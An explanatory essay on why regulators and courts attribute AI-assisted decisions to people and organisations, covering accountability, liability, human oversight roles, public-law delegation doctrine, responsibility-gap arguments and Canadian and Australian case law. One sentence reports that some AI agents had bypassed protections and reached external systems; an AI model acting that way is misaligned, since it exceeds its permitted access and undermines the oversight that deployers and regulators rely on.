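# Why Regulators Treat AI-Assisted Decisions as Human Decisions, and What Governance Follows

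## What an AI-assisted decision is

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after receiving a score, recommendation, summary or draft from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, a judge may consult a computed risk of reoffending before passing sentence, and a bank employee may look at a credit score before refusing a loan. An automated decision takes effect without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the person understands the case, exercises judgement and can change the outcome.

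When a person makes a decision with an AI system's help, regulators and courts generally treat it as the decision of that person and their organisation, and both must answer for it much as they would if no AI had been used. The Jersey Financial Services Commission (JFSC), the island's financial regulator, tells firms in its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026) that they "remain accountable for outcomes when they use AI", as with any other technology. *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (Hinks, 2026) reports a similar warning from the UK's Financial Reporting Council that people will remain accountable for audit quality.

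The principle raises two questions. The first is whether the person controls the outcome or only formally approves it. The second is whether the AI system's help should change the governance standard the person must meet (the controls, records and checks that make a decision defensible). There are arguments for a lighter standard, because the person has better information, and for a heavier one, because the person must check the tool as well as decide the case.

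### A refused loan

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for a personal loan. The bank runs her application through an AI system it bought from a software company. The system estimates the chance that she will default and recommends refusal. A lending officer reads the recommendation and refuses the loan.

Besides the applicant and the officer, four parties have a stake in that refusal. A senior manager runs the bank's retail lending. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work. The software company is the supplier, which is roughly what the EU's AI Act calls the "provider". A financial regulator supervises the bank.

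The system produces an output. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes three main types in *Definitions*, a guidance page it is reviewing because of the Data (Use and Access) Act. These are predictions (this person will not default), recommendations (this reader would like that article) and classifications (this email is spam). Generative systems add summaries and drafts. In an AI-assisted process, a person considers the output with any other information they have, then acts. That act is the decision, and the score does not affect the applicant until the officer enters her refusal.

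Either kind of process can use the same model. If the bank connected the score directly to the program that sends its letters, the refusal would become an automated decision, even though the score would be the same. So to tell whether a decision is AI-assisted, one has to look beyond the software to what happens between the score and the letter.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, cut that interval more finely. They separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and assign a different responsibility to each stage. Applied to the loan, their scheme looks like this:

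| Stage | In the loan example | What someone must answer for | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The system estimates the applicant's chance of default | Whether the estimate is accurate and fair | The model's owner and the bank |
| Recommendation | The system proposes refusal | The grounds, including any attribute a lender may not use | The owner of the recommending system and whoever set its objective |
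| Decision | The officer refuses | Whether she exercised judgement and could in fact have overridden the system | The officer and whoever gave her the authority |
| Execution | The bank sends the refusal and closes the application | Whether the bank had authority to act and can reverse the step | The bank |

The scheme is the three writers' own synthesis, not a statement of law, but it helps to locate a fault. A language model may infer from the applicant's name that she is a woman, and that inference may affect its recommendation. The officer could then weigh the file carefully and still refuse the application unfairly, because the fault arose before the officer opened the file.

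An AI system's output can also count as a decision. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies on it decisively.

### Who decided, who must explain and who pays

People often use "responsible" for three separate legal and institutional relationships, and the loan shows how far apart they can come.

Attribution is the legal step of treating a decision as the act of a particular person or organisation. The officer refused the loan on the bank's behalf, so the law will normally attribute the refusal to the bank, and not to the software. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, published a statement on how the private law of England and Wales deals with harm from AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the reasoning, which starts from the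 premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. The Taskforce also considers a company more likely to be liable for a chatbot's statement if the company adopts it as its own. That point concerns statements, but a lending officer does something similar when she turns a recommendation into a refusal.

The public administration scholar Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without possible consequences, Bovens argues, the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them, so an ombudsman with no power to fine anyone can still hold an official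 to account. Transparency alone is not accountability. A bank that posts a description of its scoring model online has been open about the model, but it has not accounted to anyone for refusing a particular applicant.

Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his definition of accountability applies easily to a bank. For any decision, one can ask who has to explain it, which forum can demand the explanation, what conduct it must cover, and what may happen to the person who gives it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) recommends asking these questions rather than treating accountability as something left with the human after automation.

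For the loan they have several answers at once:

- The officer owes an account to her line manager, who can discipline her. The JFSC wants firms to train staff to explain, in plain terms, how they reached an AI-assisted decision.
- The senior manager owes one to the financial regulator. Under the UK's senior managers regime, the person in charge of retail lending is accountable for the AI used in it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI governance is becoming named accountability*, even though nobody rewrote the job description. That manager must be able to show reasonable steps, meaning the precautions they took to prevent a breach in their area.
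- The bank owes one to the regulator for its lending as a whole, and to whatever body hears the applicant's complaint.

Liability is the legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm or breach. There may be none here, because a mistaken refusal is not automatically unlawful. In English law, a negligence claim would need a duty, a breach of it, and foreseeable harm caused by the breach. If the refusal was unlawful, the applicant would ordinarily claim against the bank, since an employer can be vicariously liable for how its employees use AI. The bank might then try to recover its loss from the supplier. Freshfields reports that, in the Taskforce's view, contracts will usually determine how the companies in an AI supply chain divide such losses.

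Accountability and liability can therefore fall on different parties. The bank may have to justify a refusal even when it owes no money for it, while the supplier may pay the bank under their contract without explaining anything to the applicant.

Neither one guarantees control, either. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* treats authority to act as separate from both, since a person may have authority but little information, or may have to answer for a process whose design they cannot alter. The lending officer could easily be in both positions. She can grant or refuse the loan, but she did not choose the model and may not know which facts determined the score.

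### Approving each case and overseeing a system

How much control a person has depends partly on their position in the process. Writers usually describe the person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial metaphor with a causal test.

A person has a constitutive role if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and a corrective role if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare a person in the constitutive role to a gate and a person in the corrective role to a switch.

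One way to apply the test to the bank is to ask what would happen if all the staff went home. Refusal letters would stop if the officer must approve every refusal, but they would keep going out if the system refuses applicants by itself while an employee watches a dashboard. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it becomes, because nothing takes effect without it.

Older classifications tend to obscure this break. On the scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. The levels are only one step apart, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because if the human does nothing, the process stops at level five and continues at level six.

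Corrective roles also differ in whom they can help. An employee who watches refusals as they happen can stop one before it takes effect. If the employee instead audits last week's refusals to improve the system, the correction helps later applicants but comes too late for the original ones. The workplace study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) examined this kind of periodic review. A bank can also set limits before the system runs, such as barring it from refusing anyone above a certain income, and revise them based on the results. The individual applicant needs someone to be able to intervene before her letter goes out, which is still possible when refusals wait overnight for batch review.

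None of this amounts to human oversight, which in this field means monitoring an AI system with the ability to intervene, whether or not anyone reviews each output. Baum and Laux set a demanding standard for it: the overseer must be systematically prepared for the job and able to monitor operations consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the system's risks substantially. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, but does so without genuine judgement, is not an overseer. A well-prepared monitor who sees only some of the cases may protect applicants better than that person.

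Darapaneni and colleagues use a hypothetical example to illustrate how human approval can lose its value. An AI agent at a lender proposes loan restructurings, referrals to debt collection and account freezes, and one person reviews about 300 proposals a day. Over an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves about 96 seconds for each. Every freeze needs the reviewer's approval, yet Darapaneni and colleagues regard the approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed, and they hold the lender answerable for the frozen accounts. They acknowledge that no court has yet divided responsibility between a company that deploys such an agent and the person who reviews its work.

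A bank may well ask its lending officer both to decide each case and to watch for faults in the system. Baum and Laux see nothing illogical in this, but they think the officer loses critical distance and is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They propose that someone independent of the daily work review patterns across many decisions, which may reveal faults that are invisible in a single file. They would also design the officer's screen to show when her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

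Even a conscientious officer can gradually lose her independence from the system. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who forms a judgement separately and then weighs the machine's output from one whose judgement depends on how the machine represents the case. An officer who reads the applicant's bank statements before looking at the score resembles the first. But after some years of seeing scores, her sense of what a risky applicant looks like may have come largely from the system, which makes her second opinion a weaker check on it.

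Regulators draw these lines in different places. The JFSC defines human oversight broadly enough to include compulsory approval before action, so a Jersey bank could call its officer's sign-off oversight where Baum and Laux would not. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, sets out a spectrum of five human roles. In the "consultant" role, the AI system recommends and the human decides; in the "approver" role, the system prepares an action and the human authorises it. The lending officer could be in either role when she presses the same button, depending on whether she works through the case or signs off a refusal that is ready to send.

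Some senior officials now doubt that the button deserves so much attention. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think it matters more that firms retain overall accountability. On that view, a regulator examining the refused loan would look beyond the officer's approval and examine how the bank chose the system, how it tests the recommendations, and whether the officer had the time and information to disagree with them.

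## Why responsibility stays with a person

On 8 October 2026 the ICO applied the same principle to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and have far more independence than a credit score. It had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about them. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, and some had reached external systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

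The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, says that agents are not legal entities and that nobody should treat them as such, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on online advertising, adds that an organisation "can't transfer its responsibility" by having an agent run its campaigns. The January report carries less weight because the ICO's *Next steps* describes it as early thinking, not guidance. Still, if a company is responsible for an agent that plans and acts by itself, it is hard to see how a bank could avoid responsibility for a refusal that its own officer entered.

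These statements are more assertion than argument. The arguments for the rule come from several areas of law and from moral philosophy, and they don't all support the same version of it.

### Software cannot hold a duty

People and companies have legal personality, which means they can hold rights and duties, and can sue and be sued. AI systems lack it, so the bank's scoring system cannot owe the loan applicant a duty of care or pay her damages. It also cannot hold a licence. The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars any person from carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation or an exemption, and only a person can obtain either.

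This is correct, but ruling out the software as a defendant does not supply another one. A storm has no legal personality either, and there may be nobody to sue for the damage it causes. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, warned in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) of "liability gaps" in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) quotes the passage.

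A year later the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce was more confident. According to Freshfields' summary, it concluded that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a wholly new liability regime. But the Taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. If the deployer has taken proper care too, someone suing in negligence may find nobody liable.

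Legislatures can also create legal persons, as they did with companies and as New Zealand's parliament did with the Whanganui River in 2017. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Law Commission doubts that any AI system is yet advanced enough to warrant legal personality but expects the option to come up more often. The reasons Legal Futures lists in favour include filling gaps in liability and encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability.

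That separation is also the main danger. *Of, for, and by the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) argues that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from the consequences of their own conduct. If an AI system had legal personality but no assets, someone it harmed could sue it and recover nothing, while the people behind it could avoid liability. AI systems' lack of legal personality is therefore a choice the law has made, and other arguments are needed to justify keeping it.

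### Powers that belong to an office

Public law provides a stronger argument, though only for public bodies. Parliament usually gives a power to a particular office-holder or body, which by default cannot delegate it without legal authority. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board had power to discipline dockers but had left suspensions to the port manager. The Court of Appeal held the suspensions invalid because the board had no authority to delegate that power.

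Government could not function if courts required ministers to make every decision personally. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of a food factory challenged its wartime requisition because an official had made the decision and the people to whom the law gave the power had never considered the matter. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, replied that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so when an official in the department decides, the law treats the decision as the minister's own. The minister then answers to Parliament for the decision, and also for the choice of official if the task went to someone too junior.

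The Carltona principle therefore treats an official's decision as the minister's own rather than permitting the minister to delegate it, and a statute can exclude the principle. In *R v Adams* (2020) the Supreme Court held that a 1972 order required the Secretary of State to consider each interim custody order personally. A junior minister had made the custody order under which Gerry Adams was detained, so the detention was unlawful and the court quashed his convictions for trying to escape.

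It is hard to count a program as one of the minister's officials, because Lord Greene's reasoning depends on a chain of command made up of people whose competence the minister can judge and who can explain themselves to the minister. There is still a case for it, since a department that can act through thousands of caseworkers could arguably act through software they supervise. But when Parliament wanted computers to make benefit decisions, it legislated for that. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain decisions for the Secretary of State without anyone looking at the individual case, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

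No general statute does the same across government. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports that the Law Commission has begun a project on whether public bodies need new legislation for automated decisions, an issue the Commission thinks could reasonably be called the most significant current challenge in public law. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation tells the country's regulators that they may use AI to sort applications by risk or check them for missing information, but that an authorised decision-maker must make any decision that affects people's rights. Canadian visa litigation depends on a similar distinction between assisting an officer and replacing one, as Law360 Canada's *When AI starts making administrative decisions* explains.

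The rule against fettering discretion also stops officials from formally keeping a power while giving it away in practice. An official may adopt a policy but must not apply it so rigidly that they stop considering each case. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the Board had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy because the Board remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

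In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse permission for such land unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed the refusal because, by treating a colleague's objection as conclusive, the housing minister had fettered his own discretion and in effect handed the decision to someone else. An official who always refuses when a risk score is high treats the score as the housing minister treated that objection.

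Under these rules, the office-holder must actually decide, with an open mind. The rules give much less guidance on who should face the consequences of a bad decision. Under Carltona, Parliament directs its questions to the minister, and they barely concern the official who signed the requisition. The rules also do not bind a private lender, which has no statutory discretion to fetter and may automate its refusals as far as other law allows.

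### Duties that follow the activity

A bank's obligations come mostly from technology-neutral rules, which impose the same duty whatever tool the bank uses. Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender must not discriminate unlawfully when it provides a service. An applicant who is refused a loan because of her race has the same complaint whether the refusal resulted from a loan officer's prejudice or from bias in a model's training data.

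*AdTech 3.0* applies this approach to data protection. The ICO's central finding is that language models and agents create no new set of requirements for online advertising, although they can change how organisations need to understand and apply the existing ones. Under a neutral rule, the duty stays the same, but the work needed to meet it can vary. For example, an advertiser that relies on a supplier's agent needs evidence about its data sources and controls, and the ICO does not think that labels or contractual assurances are enough.

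Neutral rules are also hard to apply where a duty depends on what someone knew or intended. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The law on mistake depended on what one party had known, but no human had been watching the trades. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind instead. This worked because the software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so the programmer's knowledge was a fair guide to what it would do. The approach is less clearly suited to a system whose programmers cannot predict its output.

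In regulated finance, buying an AI tool from another company makes little difference to who is responsible for decisions made with it. Well before banks began to buy language models, financial regulators had established that a firm remains responsible for the tasks it outsources. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes financial firms that use outside technology services "fully responsible" at all times for meeting their legal obligations. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's outsourcing rules take the same position, and add that senior people cannot delegate their own responsibility by outsourcing. A bank that runs bought software on its own computers may not be outsourcing in the strict sense, but it would be strange if the bank were less responsible for a contractor's program than for the work of a contractor's clerks.

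The rule does not apply in every area of law. In English negligence law, a person who takes care in choosing an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness. The exceptions are called non-delegable duties. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by a contractor, and the Supreme Court held that the council owed her such a duty. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the Taskforce expanded its analysis of how these duties apply to AI in its final statement. So the outsourcing rule is a policy that regulators chose for the firms they supervise. They had a practical reason, since a regulator can discipline a bank it has licensed but may have no power over the company that wrote the software.

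### Answers, sanctions and evasion

Suppose the law had none of these rules. There would still be reasons to want a person or an organisation behind each decision.

A bank that turns down an applicant owes her an answer. She wants to know the reason and be able to dispute it. A language model could write her a fluent letter, but the letter would commit the bank to nothing unless someone there took responsibility for it and could reverse the refusal if she turned out to be right. The Ministry for Regulation expects reviewers to be able to explain and defend a decision independently of the AI system's suggestion.

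Naming an officer does not meet that demanding test. The law firm Wiggin, summarising the Law Commission's paper, points out that public decision-makers must show that they considered only relevant factors. They cannot show this if no one can tell which factors went into a system's output. The officer can say that she relied on the score, but she cannot give the reasons behind it. This argument may be a reason not to use an opaque system for such decisions at all, rather than a reason to hold the officer responsible for its output.

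Responsibility also stays with a person for the sake of deterrence, since a fine changes behaviour only if someone would rather not pay it. Retraining a model after a mistake may well improve its output, but someone has to want to pay for it. Companies, like models, have no feelings, but their managers and owners have careers and capital at stake. The Law Commission noticed the same problem when it considered legal personality for AI systems, and said there would have to be some way to sanction a system that committed a crime.

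But deterrence can be a reason to place responsibility on someone other than the person closest to the harm. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, argues for placing the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. If a scoring model is biased against applicants from certain postcodes, that party is probably the supplier or the bank's own model team, not an officer who sees one file at a time.

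The last reason is that firms could otherwise use software to evade responsibility. Two banks might refuse the same applicants on the same unlawful grounds, one through prejudiced staff and the other through a model trained on those staff members' old decisions. If the second bank escaped blame, every lender would have a motive to buy such a model. I think this is the most persuasive practical argument because it does not depend on what software is or whether it can be at fault.

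It applies equally to a bank that uses a junior employee to take the blame for its software, an arrangement the anthropologist Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour when they know enough about it and have enough control over it. A learning system can change the rules it acts on while in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. In his view, blaming them would be unfair, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

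Sparrow makes a similar point with a military example in *Killer Robots* (2007). An autonomous weapon deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have tried to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose its own targets. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target, and blaming the commander seems less fair the more independent the weapon is. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Since Sparrow believes that someone must be responsible for deaths in a just war, he concludes that armies should not use these weapons. His argument does not excuse an army that has already used them.

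Both writers had in mind machines that act without a person in between. An AI-assisted decision has such a person, which narrows the responsibility gap but may not close it. The lending officer controls the refusal but not the score. If she cannot detect a flaw in the score, she lacks the knowledge that Matthias thought necessary for blame.

Some replies locate the missing control in the people who oversee the machine. Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm, and argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) treats such machines as part of collaborations that humans supervise and direct, so responsibility should usually follow the human roles. The ICO takes a similar view. It concedes that developers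 and deployers lack full control over agents' behaviour, but they still control whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to tolerate.

This reply works well for organisations that take a known risk, but less well for a bank that tested its model carefully and still refused one applicant because of a flaw nobody could have foreseen. The bank accepted some risk of error, but so does every lender that employs people, and it is hard to blame the bank for that refusal as one would blame a bank that had ignored a warning.

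Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He denies that the technology creates a gap, because he sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new kinds of entity. Separately, the law can require compensation without blame. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrongdoing without being at fault itself, and legislatures can impose strict liability, which requires no fault, or compulsory insurance.

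But people may want more than compensation. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that people harmed by robots will look for someone who deserves punishment and often find no one. One risk is that they will settle on a scapegoat.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating responsibility as a single thing. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, the last being people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm. On that view, a regulator can close some gaps and leave others open, for example by requiring the bank to explain its refusals and compensate applicants even if no individual there deserves blame for a given error. The replies to Matthias are therefore convincing about organisations' duty to answer for decisions,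 but much less convincing about personal guilt. The rule on AI-assisted decisions depends mostly on the organisations' duty.

### From "someone" to the person at the screen

The arguments above show that a person must answer for the decision, but not that it must be the person who pressed the button. The bank is a legal person, holds the licence, owes the regulatory duties and chose the model. The officer may have been the last human to handle the file, but we can infer little from that alone about what she knew or could have changed.

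So many people contribute to an organisation's decision that it is hard to say who should account for it. Bovens called this the problem of many hands and set out four ways of dealing with it. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, hold the person at the top to account on everyone's behalf, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or ask each person to answer for their own contribution. Under the last approach, the forum would ask the loan officer whether she read the file and considered the applicant's explanation. It would ask whoever approved the purchase of the model why the bank bought one it could not explain.

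In its January chapter, the ICO also says that AI agency does not remove "human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" for processing personal data. It rejects making end users solely responsible for governing agents available to the public, since they are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills. It expects suppliers to govern their systems before selling them. A bank employee has more training than a member of the public but may be no better able to inspect a model the bank has bought.

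Several companies' tools may contribute to a single action by an AI agent, and it is not settled which company is then responsible. Data protection law gives the main duties to the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer to a "processor" that acts on its behalf. On the day of Nevinson's warning, the ICO opened a call for evidence that covered this problem among others. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the call is not binding, but that the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. One request, described in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026), concerns what developers should tell deployers so that the companies can work out which of them is the controller. The ICO is sure that autonomy excuses nobody, but it is still collecting evidence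 on how to divide the responsibility.

Sometimes the individual nearest the output is the right person to answer for the decision. A statute may require a particular office-holder to decide personally, as the 1972 order did in Adams's case. The officer may also have had information that the system lacked. If the applicant had shown her a letter confirming a new job, and she had refused the loan without reading it because the score was low, the fault would be largely hers, whether or not the bank had chosen its software well.

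## How courts review official decisions made with software

A visa officer who refuses an application is in a similar position to the lending officer, but a court can examine the refusal through judicial review. The judge checks whether the official had the power to decide, gave the person a fair chance to put their case, and reached a conclusion that the law and the evidence could support. The judge does not normally make the decision afresh. A judge who finds a serious flaw sets the decision aside and sends the case back, and the next official may refuse the application again.

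In Canada, the main test comes from the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vavilov* (2019). A decision is reasonable if it follows a coherent line of reasoning that the facts and the law justify. Judges start with the reasons the official gave, avoid reweighing the evidence, and expect the challenger to prove that the decision is flawed. Courts assess procedural fairness separately, and visa applicants are entitled to little of it because foreigners have no unqualified right to enter the country.

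### What Chinook does

Since March 2018, officers at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, have used a tool called Chinook to process applications for temporary visas and permits. It takes an applicant's details from the department's main database and shows them on one screen. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, Chinook has increased the number of applications processed by up to 35%, depending on the office. The Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024) describes two of Chinook's modules. Module 3 sorts the application into columns such as age and marital status, and Module 4 offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt.

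Applicants suspect that an officer who reads columns and picks reasons from a menu may never open the documents. IRCC warns officers against this in a message they see when they enter Chinook, according to a court affidavit quoted in Meurrens on Immigration. The department tells them that the tool does not replace reviewing documents and asks them to write an individual note if the generated reasons are not their own.

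IRCC also denies that Chinook is AI. Its *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that has no built-in decision-making algorithms and neither makes nor recommends decisions. If that is right, a refusal prepared in Chinook is not strictly an AI-assisted decision. The cases still matter for AI, partly because judges have worded their rulings to cover it. IRCC acknowledges that Chinook also displays notes from other systems, including advanced analytics.

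### An officer decided

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, wanted to start a business in British Columbia installing and servicing lifts and escalators. In March 2022, an officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused him a work permit. His business plan forecast a first-year profit of more than $540,000 but gave no evidence of any clients, and the officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada when the permit expired.

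In the Federal Court case *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), the applicant argued that the decision was based on AI, namely the Chinook software, and could not be considered reasonable until the immigration department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Brown dismissed the claim. The evidence was that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which the department disputes, but he did not think this affected the case. He wrote that a court should uphold or set aside a decision according to whether it is reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", and that any other approach "would elevate process over substance".

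His conclusion depends on attributing the refusal to the officer, which allowed the judge to assess it like any other. If software had refused the permit, the court would have had to ask whether the officer had used the power at all. The judgment does not examine how much the assembled input influenced the officer.

*AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) calls *Haghshenas* the leading authority. IRCC told the committee that the ruling makes an officer's use of Chinook irrelevant. Karas and Asadi (2026) read the ruling more narrowly in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. They think it defeats a general objection to the tool, but an applicant can still succeed by connecting the tool to a specific error.

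### A letter with no decision behind it

An Australian tax case shows what a person can lose when a court finds that no human made a decision. The taxpayer, Pintarich, owed about A$1.17 million in tax and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest on it. Sladen's *Decisions, decisions, decisions* recounts that a tax officer entered information into a computer-based template, which produced a letter sent in December 2014. The letter appeared to accept a lump sum, paid by 30 January 2015, as full settlement of both tax and interest. He paid, but the tax office later maintained that it had never decided to cancel the interest.

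In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that, under the majority's test, a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The majority agreed that a natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but found that nobody had gone through the mental process, so there was no decision for him to rely on.

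Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how officials now make them, and that an agency should not be able to disown something it had issued in the form of a decision. The dissent is more convincing on fairness, because Pintarich could not have known what the officer was thinking, while the tax office controlled both the template and the officer. But the majority's finding was about the facts of one letter, and it does not make every computer-generated decision invalid. Legislation can also give a computer's output legal effect.

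The High Court refused Pintarich permission to appeal. In 2026, the full Federal Court gave more weight to outward appearances in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten*. According to Moray's *Actions speak louder than intent*, the judges unanimously held that whether an act is a decision under a statute depends largely on its objective character, and the official's belief or label does not settle the matter. The case concerned an online safety regulator's action rather than a computer-generated letter, so it does not directly answer *Pintarich*, but its emphasis is closer to Kerr's.

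Haghshenas lost one of his arguments because an officer had made the decision. For a citizen or applicant, that is still a better position than that of Pintarich, who lost his whole case because no one had made a decision for a judge to review.

### Reasons that do not answer the applicant

In practice, Canadian applicants who attack the tool usually fail, and those who attack the officer's reasons have a much better chance.

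An officer refused a work permit to Afzal Raja, who had run a restaurant in Iran for three decades and planned to open another in Ontario. Raja argued that the Chinook software let officers produce notes in a fraction of the usual time and so led to inadequate assessments. In *Raja v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Justice Ahmed of the Federal Court replied that Raja could have shown how the tool made the process unfair in his own case, but had offered no evidence that it did. The officer had also wrongly stated that Raja was not listed as a director of his company, but the judge treated this as a minor error because the refusal did not depend on it alone.

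Ten days later, in *Safarian v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), the Federal Court ruled for Farshid Safarian without requiring him to prove anything about Chinook. Safarian, an industrial engineer, wanted to study for a Master of Business Administration (MBA), and his employer had promised him a higher position when he graduated. The officer doubted the plan because his earlier degree was in another field, he had held the same job for seven years, and the employer's letter did not mention a pay rise. Justice Grammond called these reasons "devoid of logic", since people often take an MBA after a first degree in another field and some years of work.

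Much of the officer's note consisted of stock sentences that appeared to come from Chinook. Grammond did not object to stock sentences as such, but a court must be satisfied that the officer considered the facts of the case. At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a better reason for the refusal, that Safarian's duties would stay the same after his promotion. The judge rejected it because the officer had never given it. The court took a similar approach in *Bista* (2026), covered in Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case*. Attributing the decision to the officer is useful here because the government then has to defend the officer's reasons and cannot invent better ones later.

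The same judge decided the Federal Court case *Khosravi v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023) five days later. Kimia Khosravi had left engineering for tourism and wanted a diploma in hotel management so that she could build a resort on family land in northern Iran. In three stock sentences, the officer dismissed the course as beneath her existing qualifications, redundant and too expensive. Grammond thought the officer had picked out a few facts, ticked the matching boxes and missed the point of the application. He did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but he warned that if a tool gives an officer a "truncated vision" of an application, the decision may well be unreasonable.

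A court can uphold a decision that gives only stock reasons if the applicant gave the officer little to answer. In the Federal Court's *Dhaliwal v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the applicant complained that a brief refusal ignored his family ties in India, but he had not told the officer about them. Justice Grant added that a failure to consider evidence is mainly a question of reasonableness, whether or not the official used AI.

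Grant's November 2026 ruling in *Horvath* shows that this approach can work well when nobody knows the source of an error. A refugee tribunal had stripped a man of his refugee status, partly on the strength of a quotation from a Federal Court judgment that did not exist. The quotation said that Canadian courts had consistently treated criminal harassment as a serious crime, which was the point the tribunal had to decide. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that no one raised AI in the case and that the man's lawyer attributed the mistake to carelessness. The tribunal tells its members not to use AI in their decisions. Grant sent the case back despite finding it "completely unclear" how the quotation had arisen.

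### Influence that leaves no trace

This approach works less well when a tool influences a decision but the reasons look sound. Suppose an automated warning prompts an officer to search an application for problems. The officer finds a real weakness and writes a careful refusal. Without the warning, the same officer might have granted the application, perhaps reasonably. A judge who reads only the reasons would uphold either result. The warning could have changed the outcome without anyone outside the department finding out.

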